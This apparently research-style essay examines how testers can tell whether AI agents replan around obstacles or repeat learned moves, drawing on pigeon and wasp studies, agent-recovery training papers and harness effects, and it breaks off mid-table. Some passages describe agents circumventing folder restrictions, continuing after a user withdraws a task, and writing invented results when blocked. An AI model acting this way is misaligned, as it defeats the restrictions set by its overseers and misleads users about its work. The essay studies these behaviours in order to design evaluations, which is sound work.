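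*EvoBelief* (2026) compared simulated environments that mostly matched an agent's prior expectations with ones where a hidden rule contradicted them. The agent, which relied on those expectations, did well in the matching environments but almost always failed in the others, so general weakness can't explain the failures. The paper also introduced a system that runs experiments and keeps the rules that pass its checks. When a hidden rule changed without notice, this system did no better than the original agent at first, but it did better after learning the new rule. A memorized answer would not produce that pattern. However, the experiments and stored rules are part of the software around the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the model alone.

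Human baselines help show whether the tester has made the clue too obscure. If people with the same tools and log rarely find the invented rule, an agent's failure shows little about how it replans. Familiar patterns can also mislead people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in everyday reasoning problems led people and language models to make similar mistakes, so a drop in performance after a small change is not unique to language models.

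Developers may also train agents on unfamiliar obstacles, so the tester should hold back whole families of rules. Suppose a program generates rules about the size of the last file opened, moved or copied. An agent that has practiced with some of these rules may do well on the rest because it has learned to compare sizes. Rules about the order of actions would better test whether it can handle something new.

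In training experiments by Singh and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved 11.1% of the test tasks with changed environments after reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, and 29.5% when half of its training tasks also had changed environments. On changed tasks from a different benchmark, the rate rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. The test tasks were new, but the same software generated the changes for training and testing, so the model may have learned what kinds of change to expect.

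### What outsiders cannot know about training data

No outsider can prove that an obstacle is absent from a model's training data. Developers rarely release the full data, and searching it for exact wording would miss an equivalent problem worded differently. Asking a model to complete a text, as in the riddle study, can show that the model has memorized it, but a model that can't reproduce a text may still have learned from it.

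Published tests also become less novel over time. Ghugare and colleagues warn that solutions to BuilderBench may end up in the training data of future models. The tester can reduce this risk by inventing rules after a model's release and keeping them private. Even then, someone may already have described an equivalent rule. The file-store rule, for example, resembles a program that sets aside memory when it opens a large file and reuses that memory for the next write, so an agent could find the remedy by analogy.

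Testers can therefore only make recall less likely as an explanation. Using many unrelated rules and reporting results for each family separately helps. Success on a single invented rule might come from a chance resemblance to something in training, but it is harder to explain success across many families that way, especially if the agent does nearly as well as on the matched familiar versions.

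## Whether recombining learned moves counts as replanning

An agent can get past an unfamiliar obstacle by putting familiar moves in a new order. On one view, this isn't replanning, because the agent had already learned every move. On another, all planning arranges known moves, so whether this counts as replanning depends on how the agent chose the arrangement. Psychologists have debated the question for about a century, mostly in relation to animals, and their experiments suggest ways to test AI agents.

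### Two views of a new combination

In 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described chimpanzees that could not reach a hanging banana. After jumping for it without success, one of them paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved a box closer to the banana and jumped from it. Köhler attributed such sudden, complete solutions to insight. *The irreconcilability of insight* (Shupe, 2024) quotes Maier's 1929 definition of insight as spontaneously bringing together two elements of past experience with no earlier association between them. By that standard, an intelligent solution is a new combination of old moves.

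Robert Epstein, a behavioral psychologist, argues that learning history can explain such combinations, and he extends the argument to people. *Why Private Events Are Associative* (Epstein, 2009) describes thinking as "covert autochaining", in which each response, even a private one, acts as a stimulus that changes the probability of the next. If this is right, human planning is also a chain of learned responses, and calling an agent's recovery a chain does not distinguish it from a person's plan.

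According to *From Something Old to Something New* (2022), cognitive scientists also typically model creativity as a process that combines information the mind already holds. In *Is Insight Merely Response Chaining?* (1986), a reply to Epstein, Ellen and Pate concluded that the two camps differ in attitude and that no experiment can settle the matter. They may be right about the label "insight", but an experiment can still show whether an animal or an agent picks a combination of learned moves because of what it will achieve.

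### Pigeons that moved a box

In *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984), Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues gave eleven pigeons a version of Köhler's problem. Pigeons don't normally push objects toward targets or climb on them to reach things, so the researchers could control whether each bird had learned these skills.

In the full training, a bird learned to push a small box toward a green spot, with no banana present. Separately, it learned to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. It also spent time alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at it. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot. Other birds had only part of this training:

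| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4 | All solved the problem, one of them only after the researchers dimmed the filming lights |
| Full training, but still inclined to jump and fly at the banana | 1 | Jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, plus pushing without a target | 2 | Pushed the box aimlessly; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
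| Climbing and pecking, no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking only, tested with the box already under the banana | 2 | Stretched toward the banana but did not use the box to reach it |

The successful performances look insightful. The first three birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then rather suddenly began pushing the box toward the banana. They corrected its path, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. Epstein and colleagues had never rewarded a bird for pushing the box toward the banana, and they call the performances novel.

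They also offer an explanation in which the bird never has to foresee the result:

1. The banana and the box each prompt a learned response, and the competition between the two looks like confusion.
2. Jumping at the banana has stopped paying off, so responses to the box take over.
3. The bird pushes toward the banana because training has made the banana important, as it did the green spot.
4. The box arrives under the banana, which is the bird's cue to climb and peck.

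The third step is the least certain, and Epstein and colleagues say the reason for it was still unclear. They report, though, that birds trained to push toward the spot, but not to peck the banana, pushed toward the banana only after they had learned to peck it.

The partly trained birds' failures fit both readings. A bird that planned its moves would also need to know how to push and climb, so the failures show which skills were necessary but not how the successful birds combined them. Adding more skills has the same limitation. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) reports that a bird that had also learned to open a door solved the problem quickly when the box was behind the door.

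### Adding a useless box

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested how the birds chose their moves. They first repeated the one-box experiment with two pigeons, and both eventually solved it. Then they trained pigeons to push two boxes equally well. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and metal bumps on top that kept a bird from standing on it. A pigeon that pushed a box to stand on it should have ignored the one with the funnel.

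In the two-box tests, the pigeons moved both the usable box and the useless one. One bird had solved the one-box problem in 166 seconds but failed both of its two-box tests. In the first, it moved the useless box 138 cm and the usable one 108 cm. Another bird solved all three of its two-box tests, but in the second it moved the useless box 302 cm and the usable one 183 cm. With only the usable box present, this bird needed 24 seconds, and 92% of its movements brought the box closer to the banana. In the two-box tests, between 53% and 75% of its movements of the usable box did so.

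The bird that solved these tests could tell the boxes apart, since it later learned within one session to move only the useless one for food. However, the study rests mainly on two birds, and both had practiced standing on a different box, so they had to judge from appearance which of the new boxes would hold them. Cook and Fowler expect that more direct training would have taught them this. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about new combinations of learned moves, because the one-box solutions were new and looked purposeful, but the birds apparently did not choose the box for its use.

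Shupe argues that researchers comparing animals with people should study means-end reasoning rather than insight. Psychologists usually identify human insight by people's reports of an "aha" experience, and animals cannot make such reports. Means-end reasoning is also better to study in AI agents, because a tester can check for it with choices like the one between the two boxes.

### The Sphex wasp and its critics

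The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of an animal that follows a routine without regard to its purpose. In the story that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous, the wasp brings a paralyzed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks again. One wasp reportedly did this forty times.

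Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, argues that the evidence never supported such a simple picture. The naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also found a colony of the same species where wasps soon began dragging the cricket straight in. Later results were mixed too. Of the 31 wasps Jane Brockmann tested in a study published in 1985, twelve repeated the visit through all fifteen displacements, ten broke the pattern, and nine gave up or did not finish for other reasons.

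The repeated visit may be useful. Walter Teschner, who studied other digger wasps, observed that some turn around inside the burrow so they can come out headfirst and grab the prey. Without the visit, they would have to learn another way to turn. Brockmann thought the repetition helped wasps avoid getting their prey stuck in the burrow.

Testers can misread AI agents in the same way. An agent that lists a folder's contents before every write may look rigid, but the check is sensible if other programs are changing the folder. The tester has to confirm that a repeated step cannot help before counting it as stereotyped. One striking transcript is also weak evidence of how often an agent behaves that way.

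### Four criteria for a planned combination

These experiments suggest four criteria that a tester can apply without deciding what to call the result. Suppose the agent has to save the report to the first drive, which is full, without losing the older files on it. A second drive is available for backups.

| Criterion | Test | How an agent could pass without planning |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses moves for their expected effect | Offer two familiar ways to free space, deleting temporary files and emptying the trash, but let only one free enough | It has learned to start with whichever takes up more space |
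| Its order respects dependencies | In one version, the older files have no backup, so it must copy them before deleting them. In another, an outdated backup fills the second drive, so it must delete that before copying | Error messages steer it away from the wrong order |
| It drops a step that has become useless | Provide a current backup, so that copying the older files again achieves nothing | It has learned to skip copying whenever a backup exists |
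| It can combine moves that it never practiced together | Train it on some pairs of moves and test it on others | The result of each move prompts the next, as may have happened with the pigeons |

The pigeons met the last criterion but did badly on the first, expected effect, so that criterion deserves the most weight. The tester should vary which way of freeing space works and let the agent see the file sizes beforehand. An agent that tries both ways in a fixed order will then make useless moves about half the time, much as the pigeons moved the useless box.

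The order of moves is more informative when a mistake gives no warning and can't be undone. An agent that deletes files with no backup gets no error message and can't recover them, so it has to anticipate the problem. (The tester would use expendable copies.) The pigeons, by contrast, could get down and push the box again if they climbed too early.

Dropping a useless step differs from outcome devaluation because the goal is still valuable and only the step has become unnecessary. In the maze experiment described earlier, the agent that sometimes fetched a key when there was no door partly failed this criterion.

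The test of new combinations requires control over training, so it suits small open models best. With ten moves, there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. The tester could train an agent on 60 pairs that together include every move, then test it on the other 30. If the agent did much worse on the new pairs, unfamiliar moves could not be the reason. The tester would still need to check that the two sets were equally difficult.

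### PALADIN and its catalog of failures

Agents trained to recover from errors are good test cases for these criteria because their developers describe what the agents practiced. *PALADIN* trains the model in addition to looking up each failure in its catalog of examples. The researchers inserted failures into records of tool use, cut each record off at the failure, and had GPT-5 write a recovery from that point. They then trained four models on about 50,000 records, about 80% of which contained failures.

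The share of failures from which the agents recovered rose sharply, and both the training and the lookup contributed:

| Model | Original model | Trained, without the lookup | Trained, with the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Removing the lookup erased about a third to just over half of the gain. Models that trained on failures without the written recoveries tended to retry once and missed opportunities to change the plan or switch tools. An apparently stereotyped retry can therefore come from the examples an agent learned from.

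The lookup does not meet the criterion of expected effect because it selects a response by the error alone, so two causes that produce the same message would lead to the same response. The trained model may do more than this, but the paper's example of a flexible strategy (retry, then switch tools, then stop) could also be a fixed fallback sequence. The scoring doesn't help distinguish a flexible strategy from a fixed one. GPT-5 graded the runs using guidelines that specified the expected recovery strategies, which may have favored agents that followed the catalog.

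PALADIN describes a separate test with errors missing from the catalog, on which every model recovered from more than 79% of failures. But of the twelve scores it gives for the trained models on that test, eleven match the main results to one decimal place, so it is unclear whether they come from a separate test.

The researchers also report that agents kept 95.2% of their recovery performance with unfamiliar tools. That test used the same categories of error as the training, so responses learned for each category should transfer. Most of the remaining mistakes involved logins and multi-page results, where the right response depends on the tool.

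### Fission-GRPO and practice on the model's own errors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, let the model practice on its own mistakes instead of on a prepared set. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives a reward *R*, and the training signal is

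*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation. (A tiny constant added to *σ* prevents division by zero.) Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt fails equally badly, each *R* equals *μ*, so *A* is zero and the model learns nothing.

Fission-GRPO turns a failed attempt into a new exercise. It adds the failed call and an error message to the conversation, has the model make several attempts to recover, and rewards those attempts in the same way. Another model, which can see the correct call, writes most of the error messages and is instructed to describe the fault without giving away the answer. Human reviewers judged that 96% of a sample of 100 messages did not give it away.

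On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Fission-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 46.75%, from 42.75% with ordinary GRPO. The rate of eventual success after an error rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Fission-GRPO also did better when both methods made the same number of training updates, so extra training time does not explain the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the specific error messages in training with one generic message. Accuracy was 44.00%, so practicing from failed positions accounted for 1.25 points of the four-point gain and the specific messages for the other 2.75. The model evidently learned from the content of the messages. It could have learned to diagnose faults or to match each message with a response.

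In one transcript, the model trained with Fission-GRPO seems to diagnose why its search failed. The agent had moved a log file into an archive folder and had to search the file for a keyword, but its first search returned "No such file". The model trained with ordinary GRPO guessed another path, which also failed, and then tried a command option that did not exist. The Fission-GRPO model used "find" to locate the file, moved to the right folder and completed the search. It may have chosen "find" for its expected effect, but it could also have learned an easy rule to run "find" whenever a file is missing. To tell these apart, a tester could show the agent the file's new location just before the failed search. An agent that used "find" to learn the location would then skip that command.

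The best evidence of transfer comes from two other benchmarks with different tools, conversations and errors. The 8-billion-parameter model did better than ordinary GRPO in all five settings, with success on one set of retail tasks rising from 39.1% to 51.3%. A different variant of GRPO did even better in two of the five. These figures measure overall success rather than recovery from types of failure absent from training. Neither this study nor PALADIN's withheld particular combinations of moves from training or tested whether agents dropped a step that had become useless. Both show that practice improves recovery, but neither shows whether the agents choose combinations for their expected effects.

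### A repertoire can still get around a restriction

For safety, it may not matter whether an agent planned its way past a restriction. One of Cook and Fowler's pigeons reached the banana in every two-box test, though it spent much of its effort on a useless box. An agent that knows many moves and can try them easily may likewise get into a closed folder without predicting which move will work. Twenty moves allow 20³ = 8,000 sequences of three, and an administrator who blocks one of them may leave others that work.

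How an agent selects its moves still helps predict which restrictions it will obey. In PALADIN's catalog, the response to "403 Forbidden" is to stop and report, while the response to "404 Not Found" is to check the address and, if it is correct, try another tool. Suppose a server hides a closed folder by returning 404. An agent following the catalog would then look for a way around the restriction, although it would have stopped if the server had returned 403. Whether it obeys the restriction depends on the wording of the error, so it could break the rule without planning to.

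A planning agent poses a different risk because it might work out a way around the restriction that no catalog contains. It might instead recognize that both messages refer to the same restriction and stop each time. Testing only whether it stops at "403 Forbidden" would not show which it tends to do. For either kind of agent, a safety test should therefore vary how the restriction appears, leave several working ways around it, and count how often the agent uses one.

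## Retries and prompts supplied by the harness

An agent can seem to replan, or to repeat itself blindly, because of its harness rather than its model. The harness may retry failed calls, suggest the next move, or change the model's record of a failure. A tester has to work out which part of the system produced a recovery before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Retries the model never sees

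LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware*, a guide to optional components for building agents, describes a component that retries a failed tool call up to twice by default, waiting longer each time. The model receives an error message only if all three attempts fail. In the report-saving task, a lock that cleared after two attempts would never block the model. The transcript would show one successful write and omit the two failures recorded in the drive's log.

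In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) measured the effect of such retries by recording the replies of an agent's tools and replaying them with one reply changed. When the changed reply was a timeout, their weakest agent, which ran a Llama model, passed 3 of 10 scenarios without automatic retries and all 10 with them. To pass, the agent had to admit the failure instead of making up an answer. The retry brought back the real reply, which left no failure to admit, so the improvement is not evidence that the model handles timeouts better. When the changed reply was stale data, which comes without an error, the agent passed 3 or 4 of 10 scenarios whatever fix the researchers added.

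The harness may also retry requests to the model itself, and retries at different levels multiply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports that one layer of the author's own harness tries a request three times within each of six rounds, so a single failure can lead to 18 requests. Temporal, which makes software for running long jobs reliably, advises developers to turn off the retries built into the model provider's library so that one policy controls all retries. Some harnesses also switch to a backup model when the first is unavailable, so a new approach halfway through a run may come from a different model.

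### Prompts that suggest the next move

Other harnesses leave the retry to the model but give it instructions. When a tool fails, Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* (Agent Development Kit) gives the model guidance on reflecting and correcting the call, with three retries per tool by default. When these run out, the Python version raises the original error, while the Go version instructs the model to stop using the tool. A model that then tries another tool may look adaptive when it is following an instruction. By default, the plugin also ignores failures that a tool reports inside an otherwise successful result. An agent could therefore recover well from one form of explicit failure and badly from another for reasons unrelated to the model.

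A harness can also rewrite the error message. LangChain advises developers to pass on the type of error instead of the raw message, which may contain sensitive details. Doing so can remove the diagnosis the model needs. One of LangChain's examples adds "Fix the input and retry", so a corrected call would partly reflect that advice.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add "hooks" that run at set points in a session. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can block a tool call and give the model a reason, or change the call's arguments before the tool runs. If a hook replaced the path of a full drive with the path of an empty one, the tool would save the report to a location the model never chose. Another kind of hook can tell the model it may retry a call that an automatic permission check denied.

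Persistence can come from the harness as well. Strands Agents, another toolkit, offers a "goal loop" that sends the agent back to work until its result passes a check, such as a set of software tests. By default, the loop has no limit on attempts. The forced continuation in PlanBench-XL worked similarly, but stopped after five interventions.

The effect of advice in the system prompt is harder to see because the advice is present before anything fails. ToolMaze's failure-aware prompt, for example, raised every model's score. A tester should therefore publish the full prompt with the results.

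### Limits, loop detectors and edited histories

A harness can also hide rigidity. Joshi describes guards that warn a model when it repeats a call and then stop the repetition. An agent behind such a guard may have a low repetition rate even if its model would otherwise loop. Limits on calls to a single tool can have a similar effect. When an agent reaches such a limit, LangChain by default blocks further calls to that tool with an error message and lets the agent continue with other tools. If the limit on file writes were three, an agent that seemed to abandon a failing write after three attempts might have been blocked from trying again.

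Harness limits can also make an agent look as if it gave up. Joshi's harness ends a run after about 100 steps. The log should record whether a run reached the limit or the model decided to stop, but even then it may be wrong. When Joshi tested the harness, it stored some replies that had broken off midway as complete. It also reported that a command had timed out when the command was still running and later took effect.

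In long runs, a harness may also delete old material to save space. Once the conversation reaches 100,000 tokens, LangChain's component for this removes all but the latest three tool results, but by default it leaves the calls in place. The context could then show that the model had tried to write to the first drive but not that the attempt had failed. If the model tries again, it may be only because the harness deleted the result. Gumaan's tests of remedies showed that removing the whole failed attempt can also increase repetition, at least in a small model.

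### The same error in a different place

An agent's response to an error can depend even on where the harness puts the error message. Woo and colleagues studied this in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used the three kinds of error described earlier, where the right response was to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user.

The first experiment covered six models. When a transient error stayed in the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. These models retried too little, whereas the usual concern with stereotyped retries is that agents retry too much.

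The researchers then removed the failed call and its result, and described both in a note at the end of the user's request. Without any added advice, the five models now repeated the call in at least 95% of cases, so they had been able to retry all along. However, the note also made two of them less likely to stop after unrecoverable errors, when stopping was correct. Qwen2.5-7B stopped in 30% of these cases and Qwen3-8B in 60%, both down from 100%. At least in these two models, part of the improvement seems to have come from a general tendency to call again rather than a better reading of the error. Adding one sentence of advice to the note brought both back to 100%.

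A second experiment compared five ways of delivering the error:

| Delivery | Failed call and result | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Kept | None |
| Advice in the tool's reply | Kept | One sentence of advice after the error |
| Note in the original request | Removed | A note with the call, the error and the same advice |
| Note in a new message, failure kept | Kept | The same note, in a new user message |
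| Note in a new message, failure removed | Removed | The same note, in a new user message |

The three versions with a note used identical text, but Llama models responded to them very differently. After an unrecoverable error, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the plain error, 2% with the note in the original request, and 100% with the note in a new message after the failure. A tester who used only the version with the note in the original request would wrongly conclude that this model usually continues after an unrecoverable error.

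Llama-3.1-8B had trouble stopping even with the plain error. It never stopped when the failed call was missing, wherever the note appeared, but it stopped in 98% of cases when the conversation kept the failure and added the note in a new message. Without the failed call, it kept calling tools in all 60 cases even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again." Woo and colleagues conclude that the model responds more to the structure of the conversation, including whether its own failed calls are present, than to the instruction.

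Across all models, keeping the failure and adding a new message produced more correct actions than putting the note in the original request. The advantage was 3.9 percentage points in the smaller group of models and 5.3 in the larger group. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the difference was close to zero, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse.

These tests used short, artificial conversations. The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions, using one model from each group. When the failure was kept and the note came in a new message, the two models acted correctly in 55.6% and 57.8% of cases, each 34.4 points higher than with the plain error. Delivery therefore mattered in realistic work too, though both models still often acted incorrectly.

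### What better delivery adds on ToolMaze

Woo and colleagues built the best overall version, with the failure kept and the note in a new message, into an inference engine, the program that runs the model. The engine had to recognize errors from their wording and choose the advice itself. They tested it on 100 ToolMaze tasks with three smaller models and on 50 with two larger ones:

| Models | Explicit failure | Passed without the notes | Passed with the notes |
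|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | Transient | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| 32 to 70 billion parameters | Transient | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| 32 to 70 billion parameters | Permanent | 51.0% | 62.0% |

Averaged over the two types of failure, the gain was 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. The tasks came from ToolMaze's first level, which has no alternative routes, so the gain doesn't show that the models found new ones. The notes helped the models choose between retrying after a transient failure and stopping after a permanent one, which were the only ways to pass.

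The engine gave the right advice for 29.8% of the errors. It gave no advice for 66.3% and wrongly described a permanent failure as temporary for 3.9%. When the researchers' software instead supplied advice based on the exact type of each failure, success was 16.8 points higher for the smaller models and 18.5 points higher for the larger ones. On Kraishan's benchmark, which scores the final state of longer tasks, the engine's notes had no measurable effect.

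A small test with a real coding agent, Qwen Code, shows that an agent's response to a blocked task can depend on whether it receives the notes. The agent had to fetch data from a service that required an access token it did not have. Two models each attempted six tasks. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file. Without them, it wrote a file of invented results in a third of the runs with Qwen3-8B and half of those with Qwen3-32B. Twelve runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large, and the model weights were the same in both conditions.

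### Planning one step at a time or all at once

The harness also determines how often the model has to plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* compares two formats. In the step-by-step format, the model chooses one tool call, sees the result and then chooses the next. In the full-plan format, the model writes the whole sequence of calls, and the software runs them in order. The model writes a new plan for the remaining steps only if a call fails. At that point it has seen the same kind of information as a step-by-step agent, so the formats differ mainly in when the model plans and how far ahead.

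The researchers tested four models on questions about databases and encyclopedia articles. They measured how often an agent made the same call with the same arguments at least twice while answering a question. The table gives the results for GrailQA, a set of database questions, and for groups of encyclopedia questions based on HotpotQA:

| Model | GrailQA, full plan | GrailQA, step by step | HotpotQA, full plan | HotpotQA, step by step |
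|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.9% | 29.3% | 5.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash's repetition rate was roughly 30% to 45% in the step-by-step format, compared with 1.9% to 5.9% with a full plan. When the researchers made the encyclopedia search less reliable, the rates rose to 66.9% step by step and 13.9% with a full plan. The format made little difference to repetition in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-235B.

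Repetition was associated with lower accuracy in some cases. On GrailQA, Gemini answered 84.5% of questions correctly with a full plan and 69.1% step by step. But on HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B did better step by step, with 61.5% correct compared with 51.7% with a full plan.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference in repetition but did not test either. A full-plan agent reconsiders only after a failure, so it has fewer chances to make a shortsighted retry. It also has to write a plan that reaches the final goal, which may lead it to change its strategy. If the second reason is right, the full-plan format prompts the model to replan, and some models that look rigid when they plan one step at a time can replan when prompted.

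Some changes of format make little difference. Mazumder and Lia ran Gemini in two harness styles, one of which alternated written reasoning with actions. Gemini passed 96 of 120 scenarios in both, and its score on each of the 12 fault types differed between the two styles by at most one scenario out of ten.

### Separating the model from the harness

To find out whether a behavior comes from the model or the harness, the tester can run several models in several harnesses, with the same tasks, tools and blocks. One harness should be a minimal loop that runs each call once and returns the result unchanged. It adds no advice, deletes nothing from the history, and has a step limit high enough that few runs reach it. The tester can then add retries, reflection prompts and other features one at a time.

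The log should record who started each call and what the model saw. Suppose the first drive is full and the harness retries twice before asking the model to reflect:

| Call | Started by | Result | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the first drive | Model | Failed | Nothing yet |
| The same write | Harness | Failed | Nothing yet |
| The same write | Harness | Failed | "Write failed. Consider another location." |
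| Write to the second drive | Model, after the harness's hint | Saved | "Report saved" |

The harness, not the model, made the retries, and it also suggested the change of location. At the drives, this looks like an agent that retried blindly twice and then replanned. If the tester cannot change a commercial agent's harness, comparing the tool's log with the transcript can reveal the hidden retries.

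Automatic retries also affect which runs count as recoveries. If a failure clears after one call, a harness that retries will remove the block before it reaches the model, so the run provides no evidence of how the model responds to the block. ToolMaze handles this by giving credit after a transient failure only if the model itself calls the tool again.

The tester should also run the tasks with no block, because failures caused by the inference setup could otherwise look like poor recovery. In tests by Woo and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B passed 82% of fault-free ToolMaze runs with one inference engine and 24% with another. In a separate case, a formatting problem kept an engine from recognizing any tool calls in 1,734 replies from Qwen2.5-7B.

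### Splitting the variance

Once every model has run in every harness, the tester can divide the differences into three parts. If *y*(*m*, *h*) is the result for model *m* in harness *h*, then

*y*(*m*, *h*) = *μ* + *a*(*m*) + *b*(*h*) + *c*(*m*, *h*).

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a* is the effect of the model, and *b* is the effect of the harness. The interaction, *c*, is whatever remains, which is the part that depends on the particular combination. The HotpotQA repetition rates provide a real example:

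| Model | Full plan | Step by step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.9 | 45.5 | 25.7 |
| Average | 3.25 | 23.05 | 13.15 |

For Gemini in the step-by-step format, the three effects are

*a* = 25.7 − 13.15 = 12.55,

*b* = 23.05 − 13.15 = 9.9,

*c* = 45.5 − 13.15 − 12.55 − 9.9 = 9.9.

In a two-by-two table, each effect has the same size in all four cells and differs only in sign, so the variance is the sum of the three squares:

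12.55² + 9.9² + 9.9² = 157.5 + 98.0 + 98.0 = 353.5.

The model accounts for about 45% of the variance, and the harness and the interaction between model and harness account for about 28% each. The interaction is large because Gemini repeats itself often in one format, while GPT-4.1 mini rarely does in either. Neither the model nor step-by-step planning alone explains the results well.

These shares depend on which models the tester includes. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5 mini, whose rates are 6.3% and 39.5%, raises the harness's share to about 99%, because the two models compared then respond to the format in nearly the same way. So a claim that some percentage of an agent's rigidity comes from its harness means little without the full table.

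Random variation can also look like an interaction. In a two-by-two table with 20 runs per cell and rates near 30%, chance alone would produce effects of about 5 points. The HotpotQA figures come from 1,000 questions, so chance explains little of the pattern there.

A test of replanning could apply this analysis to the share of runs in which the first repair suits the cause of the block, which is a better measure than repetition. If a model chooses suitable repairs in the minimal loop, the harness's extra prompts and retries cannot be responsible. If it does so only after a reflection prompt, it has the ability but needs the prompt to use it.

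### When the model and harness should count as one system

A test of a particular product should treat the model and its harness as one system, because people use them together. This applies to questions such as how often the product finishes tasks or whether it respects a closed folder. If an automatic retry writes to the folder during a brief lapse in its protection, the product has still breached the restriction, even though the model never chose to try again. A test of the model in a minimal loop would miss that breach.

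The combined system's behavior is poor evidence of what the model has learned or how it will behave in another product. Given the same note, Llama-3.3-70B always stopped when the harness kept the failed call and put the note in a new message after it, but almost never stopped when the harness removed the call and added the note to the original request. Behavior after the same failure may differ even between two people using the same model in Claude Code, because users can write their own hooks.

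The distinction also matters for deciding whether an agent is pursuing a goal. Suppose a user withdraws a task, but a goal loop keeps checking for the finished report and sending the agent back to work. The model may have been ready to stop each time, so a tester who wants to evaluate the model alone would have to turn off the loop or change its goal as well. A test of the whole product should leave the loop running, because continuing after the user has withdrawn the task is a problem whichever part is responsible. A developer can correct the loop's stopping rule directly, but a model that continues without the loop would need different instructions or training.

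## Weighing the rival explanations against each other

Agents rarely behave exactly as a single policy predicts. A replanning agent sometimes picks a poor repair, and a fixed fallback sequence sometimes happens to produce a good one. The tester can allow for this by assigning a probability to each possible next move under each policy. The better explanation is the policy under which the agent's actual moves were more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much better it is.

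### What each policy predicts

| Test | Fixed fallback sequence | Cue-triggered repertoire | Adaptive replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause swapped, same first symptom | Same repairs in the same order | A fitting repair, once a check turns up a familiar cue | A fitting repair, once the agent can find the cause |
| Message changed, same cause | Same first repair | Follows the new message, even against earlier evidence | Follows the message only if it bears on what will work |
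| Preferred tool disabled | Next move in the sequence | The most similar tool, or a practiced detour | Any tool or chain that gives the needed result |
| Goal changed, same block | Same repairs | Same repairs, unless the change is itself a familiar cue | A repair that serves the new goal, or stopping |
| Unfamiliar obstacle | Same repairs | The repair for the nearest familiar cue | Investigation, then a fitting repair in many cases |

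The last two columns agree about the cause swap, so that test can't separate them. They disagree most about changed goals and unfamiliar obstacles.

The tester needs two sets of episodes to turn these predictions into probabilities. For stereotyped retries, the tester uses the first set to estimate which repair the agent tends to try first and which repair follows each cue. For replanning, the tester works out which repairs would reach the goal given what the agent could know, and uses the first set only to estimate how often the agent errs. The tester then compares the two explanations on the second, held-out set. Without this separation, the tester could add an entry to the repertoire for every episode and fit every episode perfectly.

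### A worked example

Suppose there are three possible repairs and only one fits the cause in each episode. The tester draws the cause at random and scores the first repair the agent tries after it has had a chance to investigate. A fixed sequence starts with the same repair every time, so it fits with probability 1/3. Replanning predicts the fitting repair with probability 0.8. In 12 held-out episodes, the agent picks the fitting repair nine times. The likelihood ratio is

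(0.8 ÷ 1/3)⁹ × (0.2 ÷ 2/3)³ = 2.4⁹ × 0.3³ ≈ 71.

The episodes are therefore about 71 times as likely under replanning as under the fixed sequence. A tester who first thought the fixed sequence ten times as likely as replanning should now think replanning about seven times as likely as the fixed sequence.

But if the causes are familiar, an agent with a cue-triggered repertoire would also choose the fitting repair with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio between this explanation and replanning is therefore exactly 1, and would still be 1 after a thousand such episodes.

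Now suppose the tester adds six episodes with novel causes. Replanning is harder here, so it predicts the fitting repair with probability 0.6. The repertoire has no entry for these causes and does no better than chance, at 1/3. If the agent picks the fitting repair in four of the six, the ratio is

(0.6 ÷ 1/3)⁴ × (0.4 ÷ 2/3)² = 1.8⁴ × 0.6² ≈ 3.8.

Starting from equal odds, the probabilities of the three explanations change as follows:

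| Explanation | At the start | After 12 familiar episodes | After 6 novel episodes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
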